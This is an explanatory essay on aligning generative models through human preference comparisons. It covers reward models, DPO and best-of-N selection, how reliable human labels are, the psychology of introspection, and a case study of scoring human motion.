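# Aligning AI models where human preferences are hard to state or label

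## How models learn from human comparisons, and what that takes for granted

A generative model responds to a request with an output, such as a paragraph of text, a piece of music, or the structure of a possible drug. Aligning the model means adjusting it until it produces outputs that people want. Hardly anyone can write down what they want as a formula, so developers usually show people two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. They then use thousands of these answers to guide the training. This approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions.

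RLHF depends on people being able to give a useful answer when asked which of two outputs is better. They mostly can for replies to a factual query, but their answers can be weak elsewhere, mainly for human motion, music, molecules and long code. People may recognise a natural walk without being able to say what makes it natural, or disagree about a song for good reasons. A developer tires partway through reading a long program, and a chemist may not know how a compound will behave.

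### From comparisons to scores

Models learn from preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same request and a label marking which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source, since office-holders change. The person prefers the second reply, and the label records only that preference, without the reason for it or how strong it was.

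Comparing answers is easier than writing the ideal one, and it works for goals that people can recognise but not demonstrate. For these reasons, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks and used it to train game-playing agents and simulated robots, one of which learned a backflip. Their contractors compared two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to answer. A whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

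A pair tells a computer which of two outputs won. Training needs something more general, a score for any single output. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the link. It gives every output a hidden score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

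The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises that to about 73%, a gap of 2 to about 88%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Scores of 4 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of 104 and 103. A high score therefore means that an output is better than the alternatives people saw, not necessarily that it is good.

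A reward model is a neural network that computes these scores. For text, engineers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and attach a new one that returns a single number. They then adjust the network so that the labels people gave become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss over all the preference pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

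Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the output the person preferred, and $y_l$ is the other output. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred output 1 point higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred output 1 point lower. Training therefore widens the gap between the scores when people agree and keeps it small when they are split. For example, if 73 out of 100 raters choose output A over output B, the best-fitting gap is about 1.

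Real raters don't behave exactly as the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, reasoning that people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. With that correction, the predicted chance of winning cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap.

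### From scores to a changed model

The original recipe uses the scores for reinforcement learning. The generative model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left to itself this tends to go wrong, because the reward model has only seen labels for the kind of output the model used to produce. Its scores for anything very different are extrapolation, and training can drift towards outputs that score well without being any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting:

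$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

In this objective, $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their output probabilities are, with zero meaning identical, and $\tau$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The objective therefore rewards a higher score but penalizes moving away from the starting model.

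Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does away with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The trick is that the objective above has an exact solution. The best model takes the starting model's probability for each output, multiplies it by $e^{r/\tau}$, and rescales so that everything sums to one. Run that backwards and an output's score equals $\tau$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the output has become, plus a term that depends only on the request. When two outputs answer the same request, that extra term cancels. One can then put the log-ratios into the logistic loss where the scores used to be, and train the generative model on the preference pairs directly:

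$$-\log \sigma\left( \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured from where the model started. It is much simpler to run than methods that train an explicit reward model, but it still rests on the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues note that an explicit reward model can have the advantage when data efficiency is the main concern. That concern is relevant in domains where labels are scarce.

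Best-of-N selection leaves the generative model untouched. It generates N outputs for a request, scores them all and keeps the highest:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-N selection generates N responses to every request and keeps the best one. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that, in the limit, this optimises the same KL-penalised objective as reinforcement learning.

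Theorists have disagreed about how good best-of-N is. Some analyses of expected true reward found it statistically suboptimal and easy to exploit. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead considers win rate, or how often the chosen output beats a rival in a comparison, and proves that a properly tuned version is optimal under minimal conditions on the quality of the two models involved. Tuning matters because a larger N makes the batch more likely to contain a good output, but also more likely to contain one that the reward model badly overrates.

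### What the labels have to be

Reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-N selection all draw on the same preference pairs, so none of them can repair a label that meant nothing to begin with. For the labels to mean what the method needs, four things have to be true of the person giving them:

- They have a preference between these two outputs.
- They can apply it to the item in front of them, with the knowledge, time and attention they have.
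- They would give the same answer if asked again.
- They share the preference with the people the model will serve.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have worked much harder on combining labels than on checking whether there was a preference to record. They accept that the standard picture is a fair approximation when raters understand the criterion the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. These conditions probably hold for many comparisons with a clear difference in quality.

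Their evidence for the rest comes from ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (about 20%) received scores at least 15 points apart. These figures don't show how often a pairwise label would flip, because a greeting gives a rater almost no basis for a preference and a number from 0 to 100 is harder to repeat than a choice between two options. But they do make it hard to assume that people would repeat their judgments.

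Random errors don't matter very much. A rater who sometimes chooses at random pulls every output's win probability towards 50% but doesn't change the order of the outputs, which can be recovered with more labels. Errors that lean in one direction are more serious, because collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a lean in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, where the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They say it is still an open question whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

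Raters' working conditions could also bias their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that the usual mathematics treats each label as a noisy reading of one fixed preference. They let the score also depend on the rater's state, such as strain after hours of distressing material. If those states vary independently around a stable centre, their effect averages out. But if strain is common in the workforce and pushes judgements the same way, the reward model learns its effect as part of what people want. They propose a way to test this hypothesis, but nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs in preference labelling at any important scale.

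The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that everyone shares the same preferences, because it gives each output a single score regardless of who is judging. If listeners split evenly between two songs, the fitted gap between the scores is zero, whether nobody can tell the songs apart or half the listeners love the first and can't stand the second while the other half feel the reverse. Some researchers add a number for each rater that scales this gap up or down, which can account for carelessness or expertise but not for raters liking different things. Even raters who agree with one another may not resemble the eventual users. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) raise this concern in *MusicRL* about hiring a global pool of paid raters to judge music.

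### Four domains, and the time one judgement takes

Human motion models generate body movements, usually from a short description such as "jump" or "sit". Almost anyone can judge the results. For *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), ten trained annotators watched four clips at once, each about three seconds long, and picked the most natural one. For clips from one of the two generators, they picked the worst instead.

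Cideron and colleagues released to the public a music model that generates audio from a caption such as "upbeat workout music". Each user received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them, with no instructions about what to listen for. The team kept only the cases where the user had played both clips, so each label reflects up to 40 seconds of listening. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, stress that musical quality includes coherence over minutes, which a short clip can't reveal.

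When a model proposes molecules, a medicinal chemist decides which are worth pursuing. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, asked 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis to choose between two compounds at a time. They deliberately kept the question vague to get a quick gut reaction. After a trial round, the chemists complained of "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both compounds contained known toxic groups, and the researchers removed those pairs.

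Comparing programs requires people who can code, and it takes them longer than comparing video clips. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers compare pairs of programs. One judgement took 7.8 minutes on average, and the slowest 1% took more than 26 minutes. Three developers judged each pair, so a single majority label took 23.4 minutes of working time. At this pace a developer compares about eight pairs an hour, whereas the contractors who compared video clips in 2017 could compare roughly 900. Many of these programs were answers to small, self-contained exercises, so judging a change across a large codebase presumably takes longer still.

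At that price, developers look for substitutes for human labels. One is AI feedback, which means training labels that come from an AI judge (a general-purpose AI model asked to compare or rate outputs) or another model instead of a person. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had a language model label pairs of summaries, then trained a reward model on those labels in the usual way. Human evaluators preferred the resulting system to an earlier baseline 71% of the time. They preferred a system trained on human labels to the same baseline 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. However, summaries are an easy test because people can read both and check the model's choice, so the result doesn't show that AI labels would also work for molecules.

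A proxy scorer is any function whose score stands in for human judgement. Examples include an AI judge, a rule that penalises sliding feet in an animation, a formula for how drug-like a compound looks, and a suite of tests for a program. A reward model is also a proxy scorer, even when all its training labels came from people.

An expert label is a judgement by someone trained in the domain. The Novartis chemists supplied a little over 5,000 of these in several months, while the public music demo collected 300,000 preference pairs from listeners who needed no expertise.

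## Four reasons a preference can be hard to obtain

Suppose ten people compare two outputs and seven choose the first. The other three may have made a slip, had different taste, missed a flaw that mattered, or had no view until someone asked. The count is the same in each case, but the right response depends on the reason. For example, buying more labels corrects slips but doesn't resolve differences in taste.

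Four conditions account for most of the difficulty in obtaining preferences about motion, music, molecules and long code. To define them, let $r_i(y)$ be how good person $i$ finds output $y$, so person $i$ prefers A to B when $r_i(A) > r_i(B)$.

A criterion is tacit when a person applies it consistently but cannot put it into words. The score $r_i$ exists and is stable, and the label records it correctly. For example, someone may spot a stiff animated walk every time but be unable to tell the animator which joint to change.

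A preference is divided when each person's scores are stable but different people rank the outputs differently. For example, one listener wants louder drums and another wants no drums. Each listener's label is correct for that listener, so no single score can be correct for both.

A preference can be hard to obtain because a person knows what they want but can't tell which output provides it. For example, someone comparing two programs wants the one without a security hole, but may miss the hole if they have only ten minutes to read the code. Their label then reflects a poor estimate of $r_i$, which more time, attention or knowledge would improve.

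A preference is unsettled when $r_i$ does not exist before the person is asked. The person forms a view while answering, and that view depends on the question's wording, the order of the options or whatever they saw just before answering. More facts about the outputs may not help, because the person hasn't decided what to value in them.

### Checks that tell the conditions apart

If 70% of labels favor output A over output B, everyone might prefer A, with each label having a 30% chance of being a mistake. Or 70% of people might firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. Two randomly chosen raters agree 58% of the time in either case ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), so asking a second rater can't separate the two explanations. Asking the same people again can, because they repeat their own label 58% of the time if the minority labels are independent mistakes, and every time if those labels reflect taste.

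Averaging works if the minority labels are mistakes. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time with three raters, 92% with 11, and 98% with 25. If the minority labels reflect taste, more raters only give a more precise estimate of the 70%, and three users in ten still get the output they like less. Averaging can even do harm when a judgement is too hard for the raters. If a bug is so easy to miss that each rater has only a 40% chance of choosing the better program, a majority of 11 chooses it just 25% of the time.

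Ideally each check would give the following results:

| | Ask the same person again | Ask a second rater | Allow more time or tools | Ask an expert | Wait for an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit criterion | Same label | Usually the same label | Little change | Same label, perhaps with a better explanation | Fits the label, if the standard tracks the outcome |
| Divided preference | Same label | Often a different label | Disagreement remains | Experts may split too | People stay happy with different outputs |
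| Judgement out of reach | Unstable, or stable and wrong | Scattered labels, or a shared mistake | Labels change, then settle | Experts agree with each other and correct the rest | Shows which label was right |
| Unsettled preference | Changes with the wording, order or format | No dependable pattern | May change without settling | No fact for an expert to supply | No earlier preference to confirm |

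In practice the results are less clear. People remember their answers, so a repeated question should come days later, mixed in with other items. Experts who trained together may share habits as well as knowledge. Outcomes are useful for judging a drug or a program, but the closest thing to an outcome for a song is whether the listener still likes it a month later.

The remedy depends on why the preference is hard to obtain. When the criterion is tacit, preference pairs work well because people can label examples and a reward model can learn the pattern. When preferences are divided, developers need to record who gave each label so that they can train separate scores for different groups or let users choose. When labellers can't readily make a judgement, it makes sense to put more resources into each label by giving them longer sessions or test results, bringing in a specialist, or waiting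 for the outcome.

A person whose preference is unsettled has no hidden answer to recover. A developer can ask the question in the form closest to real use, show people a range of outputs before they start, and accept "no preference" as an answer, because a forced choice produces a label that looks the same in the data as a real preference.

### What people can report about their own judgements

Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) gave the classic account of tacit knowledge, which he summarised as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million without being able to say how. Polanyi noted that the police had partly got round this by letting witnesses who couldn't describe a face pick out matching noses, mouths and other features from a collection.

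Polanyi argued from examples. A decade later, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) used experiments to support a stronger claim, that people often have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked why they chose something, they give a plausible cause, which may happen to be the real one.

In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked directly.

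In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named, among other things, a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the target answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that this was probably true. For some pairs, though, many more students reported an influence than the pair could have affected.

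Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' explanations.

Smith and Miller pointed out a serious problem with the stocking study in 1978, and *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) raises it again. Shoppers usually inspect items from left to right. Suppose they follow the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one". With identical stockings, that rule leads them to choose the pair on the far right. A shopper who says "I chose on quality" has then described the rule correctly, and position mattered only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this with someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day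 of the week unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

I find this objection convincing about the stockings, but it matters less for labelling. When raters favour whichever clip plays last, the dataset is biased even if every rater honestly reports comparing quality.

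 Order effects are easy to cancel by showing each pair both ways round, and asking raters whether order swayed them is a poor substitute.

Later evidence gives less support to Nisbett and Wilson's broader claim, that people explain their own behaviour no better than an outside observer would. Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested this in five studies with 1,144 participants, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). People made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, with each option described by nine attributes. They then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these stated weights with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

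Observers saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, but the choosers' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes as the observers' estimates did, and five times as much for films. Choosers were less good at identifying the method they had used to combine the attributes than at reporting the weights. Between 35% and 47% got the method fully right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

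These participants, however, were given a list of nine attributes. Someone watching an animated walk has no list, and finding the relevant features may be the hardest part. Older studies of professionals are only loosely consistent with this. Newell and Shanks cite 13 stockbrokers whose stated weights correlated just 0.34 with the weights implied by their stock selections, even though the researchers had supplied the eight variables. They also describe a study in which family doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of decision policies and picked the three most like their own. Their actual policy was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Recognising a standard seems to be easier than stating it, as with Polanyi's witnesses.

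Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences, and the dispute continues. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes another difficulty, choice blindness. Participants choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes hands them the other one as if they had chosen it. They then explain why that face is more attractive. A written reason attached to a preference pair can therefore be sincere and fluent without having played any part in the choice.

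### When asking changes the answer

Asking people to explain a preference can also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote about an unrelated decision. The students' ratings correlated 0.55 with experts' rankings if they hadn't analysed the jams, and 0.11 if they had.

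In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler proposed that analysing reasons draws attention to criteria that are easy to name but not very important, and that rating many attributes makes the options look more alike.

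The jam result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks note in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (The MIT Press Reader) that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have forgotten or mixed up the flavours. In an early version, five people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, but that sample is too small to settle much. The students' ratings also matched the reasons they gave, so they weren't confused about their own views.

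Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for judging jam preferences, since a student who likes a sweeter jam than the experts do hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that attitudes formed by analysing reasons might be better informed, though they argue that the change in attitude can have bad consequences. The safest lesson for labelling is to collect the verdict before the explanation.

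Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more systematic effect in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered students pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large win. The students chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately. Of 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The usual explanation is that people focus on the odds when they choose between bets and on the size of the prize when they price them.

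Results like this led Slovic and others to argue that people often construct preferences when asked, instead of recalling ones they already had. They also show that the simplest check, repeating a question word for word, can miss an unsettled preference. A student might make the same choice and set the same price every time, yet the choice would still conflict with the price. A developer should therefore vary the format too, for example by comparing pairwise choices with separate ratings of the same outputs.

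### Criteria drift and written rubrics

If people can't reliably explain their choices, a developer might write the standard down in advance and have everyone follow it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a difficulty with this plan. In the study, nine professionals built automatic checks for a language model that extracted named entities (people, companies and so on) from 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad, and the software looked for checks that matched their grades.

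People needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants added criteria when they met new types of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

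That change from "all" to "most" has at least two possible explanations. The graders may have discovered what they had wanted all along, in which case the original criterion described a tacit preference badly. Or they may have lowered the standard to suit what the model could do, in which case a different model would have led them to a different standard. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show how common drift is, because it involved only nine people working on a task the researchers supplied.

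One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. High within-rater agreement can therefore hide a change of mind. A shared written criterion against hashtags hid a disagreement between two other participants. One didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, and the other wanted the name without the symbol. The software gave both participants the same check, which suited only one of them.

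Rubrics can still be useful, but this suggests writing them after people have judged some examples. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of improving a codebook, a written guide to labelling, for transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months refining the codebook in weekly meetings. AI models following the refined version matched the experts' agreed labels 57.8% of the time.

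In the alternative method, six AI models applied the earliest draft of the codebook to 6,595 utterances. Experts then labelled cases where the models disagreed strongly and explained each label, and a language model rewrote the codebook from their answers. That version reached 64.9% accuracy. When experts instead answered general questions about the rules without seeing the transcripts, the best result was 60.5%. Judging particular cases produced better instructions than discussing the rules. The experts already knew the task, so a newcomer might need longer. Even with the best codebook, about a third of the labels were wrong.

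A rubric also needs maintenance. If a criterion changes after 200 items, the first 200 labels reflect a different standard from the rest, and someone has to regrade at least a sample of them. It helps to collect an overall verdict before any scores on separate criteria, because a tacit criterion may affect only the verdict. If the verdict and the scores disagree, the rubric may be missing a criterion.

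Ordinary users of AI models mostly judge them without a rubric. They try a model on their own tasks and see how it feels, which they call vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged outputs, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow. The researchers concluded from the survey and 40 public comparisons of models that users personalise both the tasks they set and the standards they apply.

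They then simulated this with AI judges and four imaginary users. In a contest between two models on coding problems, one model's win rate for a beginner was 3% on the original prompts and 77% on prompts rewritten to suit a beginner. When the prompts were rewritten without personalising them, it was 6%. The experiment shows how much a measured preference can depend on the request, even when the simulated user stays the same. It doesn't show how real beginners would choose, because AI models played the users. A seemingly vague feeling about a model may be a clear preference about a task that wasn't in the benchmark.

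### A reviewer who changes the verdict

Real cases often combine these conditions. For example, a senior engineer might reject the design of a payment system as "wrong somehow", then approve the same design unchanged the next day.

The phrase "wrong somehow" suggests that the engineer is applying a tacit criterion, perhaps a resemblance to systems that failed in the past. But applying the same criterion twice should lead to the same verdict, so the reversal needs another explanation. The engineer may have been tired, or may have worked out overnight that the worrying part was harmless. In either case, the engineer could not make the judgement on the first day. Or the preference may be unsettled, with the engineer caring most about simplicity on Monday and about speed on Tuesday.

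Asking the engineer what changed is a sensible start, but the answer is only a lead to follow up. A week later, the engineer can review the design again along with several others from the same day, without seeing the earlier verdicts. If many verdicts change, the engineer's state that day is a likely cause. If only this one changes, the design may be borderline.

Next, it would help to give the engineer more time and a working prototype. If the verdict settles and the engineer can point to a fault, or show that there isn't one, the judgement had been out of reach without them. If the verdict keeps changing as the discussion turns from simplicity to speed, the team has to decide which matters more, and testing can't settle that. To find a tacit criterion, the team could borrow the police method and prepare versions of the design that each change one part. The engineer may reject every version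 that contains the problem, even without being able to name it.

A second reviewer is of limited help at this stage. The two could agree because both missed the same problem, or disagree because they have different priorities or because one missed something. Comparing their verdicts becomes informative once each reviewer's verdicts are stable. The outcome, such as whether the system loses payments in its first year, could settle a question about reliability but not one about how much simplicity is worth.

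Until the checks are done, neither verdict should go into a training set as a firm label. Keeping both, with the dates and the reasons, takes almost no effort. If the training method needs a single entry, it could count the pair as a tie, as Christiano and colleagues did when people found two clips equally good. But a tie would record the two outputs as about equally good, and the engineer may later find that one of them loses money.

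## Human motion: judgements people share but cannot write down as rules

Preference pairs ought to work best when nearly everyone shares a criterion but cannot easily put it into words. Human movement is a good test of this because engineers have written many formulas for what makes a movement look right, and these can be compared with people's judgements.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a Hopper, a simulated robot with a torso and one jointed leg, to do a backflip. Using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught it to flip, land upright and repeat the move. They used comparisons because people found it much harder to give consistent scores. They judged this task themselves, so the result doesn't show whether other people would have given the same labels.

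The researchers also tried writing a reward by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took two hours and produced a flip that was "a lot less elegant". In words, the formula was:

$$\text{reward} = \text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backward speed})$$

Effort here means how hard the motors push in the direction the joints are already moving. The formula doesn't account for landing upright or how smooth the flip looks, so any fast backward spin scores well. The researchers could have added more terms, but each one needs a weight, and the obvious way to choose the weights is to watch the robot and judge the result. Comparisons use that judgement directly. However, the researchers judged elegance themselves, based on two animations.

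Another robot in the same work, the Ant, shows that a standard can be easy to state in words but hard to write as a formula. The Ant's ordinary reward already included a bonus for staying upright. Contractors were told to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright", and it learned significantly better from their labels than from labels computed from that reward.

A reward may also need to cover the whole movement. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a Hopper robot that learned double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward that scored each moment separately failed to teach the double backflip, because a single moment doesn't show how many turns the robot has completed.

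### What ten raters agreed on

The best evidence on whether people agree about human movement comes from MotionPercept, a dataset that *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* introduced. It contains 18,260 questions about 73,040 generated clips. Each question shows four clips that one generator made for the same action from different random noise, so they differ more in quality than in content. Raters could also answer "all good" or "all bad", but did so on only 2.3% of questions.

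Picking the best of four clips gives three preference pairs, because the winner beats each of the others. The questions about the main generator, MDM, yielded 52,563 pairs.

The ten raters were ordinary adults from an annotation company. To measure agreement, the researchers had all ten answer the same 312 questions independently. The raters were unanimous on 82% of the questions, and two raters gave the same answer about 90% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random from the four clips.

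Some of that agreement probably comes from how the researchers ran the study. Raters had to pass a trial round, and an expert inspector checked a tenth of every batch. If the inspector disagreed with too many of the labels, the whole batch had to be relabelled. This catches carelessness, but it also teaches raters the inspector's standard. The 90% agreement is therefore among raters who shared this training, and untrained viewers might agree less.

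### A learned scorer against the formulas

The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, MotionCritic. It takes the rotation of each joint and the position of the body in every frame, and returns a single score for the clip. Training minimises the usual logistic loss over the preference pairs.

The table shows how often MotionCritic and some older scorers gave the higher score to the preferred clip. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The training used no clips from FLAME, a second generator.

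| Scorer | Basis | MDM clips | FLAME clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | Preference pairs | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Person-ground contact | Rule about the body touching the floor | 71.8% | 69.8% |
| Jerk | How abruptly acceleration changes | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Physical foot contact | Whether the body's acceleration fits its contact with the floor | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| Joint error | Distance from a recorded motion of the same action | 62.7% | 58.4% |
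| Foot-floor penetration | Feet sinking into the floor | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| MoBERT | Motions paired with descriptions, then human ratings | 49.4% | 52.4% |

Each formula covers only part of what people notice. For example, a rule about feet can't penalise an arm that twists the wrong way. Combining formulas didn't make up for this. A classifier that used four of them was right 66.5% of the time, and adding the same four to MotionCritic changed its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. MotionCritic seems to have learned most of what the formulas measure, along with a good deal that they miss.

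A formula can still be more accurate than MotionCritic when one kind of fault dominates. For clips of people sitting down, the ground-contact rule was right 90% of the time and MotionCritic 86%. MotionCritic was most accurate on walking (94%) and least accurate on eating (78%).

MotionCritic also falls short of the raters. Two raters who pick the same clip agree on all three pairs, while two who pick different clips contradict each other on only one. Agreement of 90% on the questions therefore means about 96% agreement on the pairs where both raters expressed a view, compared with 85% for MotionCritic. The model's two scores were less than 0.73 apart in 35% of the pairs it got wrong but only 9% of those it got right, so a developer could send close pairs to a person and use the model's scores for the rest.

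### How much of the standard was already in words

Raters didn't start from intuition alone. Their guidance showed examples of six faults to reject:

- unnatural poses
- movements that a body can't make
- stuttering or erratic motion
- body parts passing through each other
- tilting past the point of balance
- drifting along instead of walking

This weakens the claim that the criterion is tacit, but perhaps not by much. Raters told to reject unnatural poses must still recognise one, which is the hard part. The other faults are more concrete, and some have a matching formula. Jerk is a reasonable measure of stuttering, and the contact rules should catch drifting, but these formulas matched the raters' choices only 65% to 72% of the time. People can name a fault and agree when they see it, even when a formula for that fault picks the wrong clip.

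People seem unable to write down how much of a fault is too much, or whether a slight stutter is worse than a badly bent wrist. The criterion is therefore partly tacit, because people can name the kinds of fault but not the weight they give each one.

A direct test would ask two groups of raters which clip looks most natural, but show only one group the list of faults. If raters agreed with each other equally often within both groups, and the two groups chose the same clips, the list would have added little. If agreement were much lower in the group without the list, part of the standard that the study measured would have come from the list.

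Some evidence suggests that annotators keep individual standards even after they are trained. When the researchers trained MotionCritic on some annotators' labels and tested it on labels from others, its accuracy on MDM clips fell from 85% to 80%. They attributed the drop to differences between annotators, all of whom had followed the same guidance.

### Why a good scorer failed on new clips

MoBERT's result in the table looks odd because it is also a learned model and had done well in its own study. Voas, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced MoBERT in *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* and tested it on 1,400 motions from four generators and a set of recordings. Three crowd workers rated each motion from 0 to 4 on naturalness and on faithfulness (how well it matched its description).

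MoBERT learned to tell whether a description matched a motion by training on HumanML3D, a collection of recorded motions with descriptions. A small regression model then learned to predict the human ratings from MoBERT's internal features. On motions held out from this second step, its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.53 for naturalness and 0.62 for faithfulness. When Voas and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the five sources, the correlation for naturalness rose to 0.99.

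Overall, it did no better than chance on MotionPercept, but its errors depended on the action. It was right 70% of the time for clips of drinking and 19% of the time for clips of lifting a dumbbell, so for some actions it regularly gave the worse clip the higher score.

Unfamiliar movements are one possible reason. MoBERT's main training used only HumanML3D, while the MDM clips came from models trained on other data. But FLAME was also trained on HumanML3D, and MoBERT scored only 52% on FLAME's clips.

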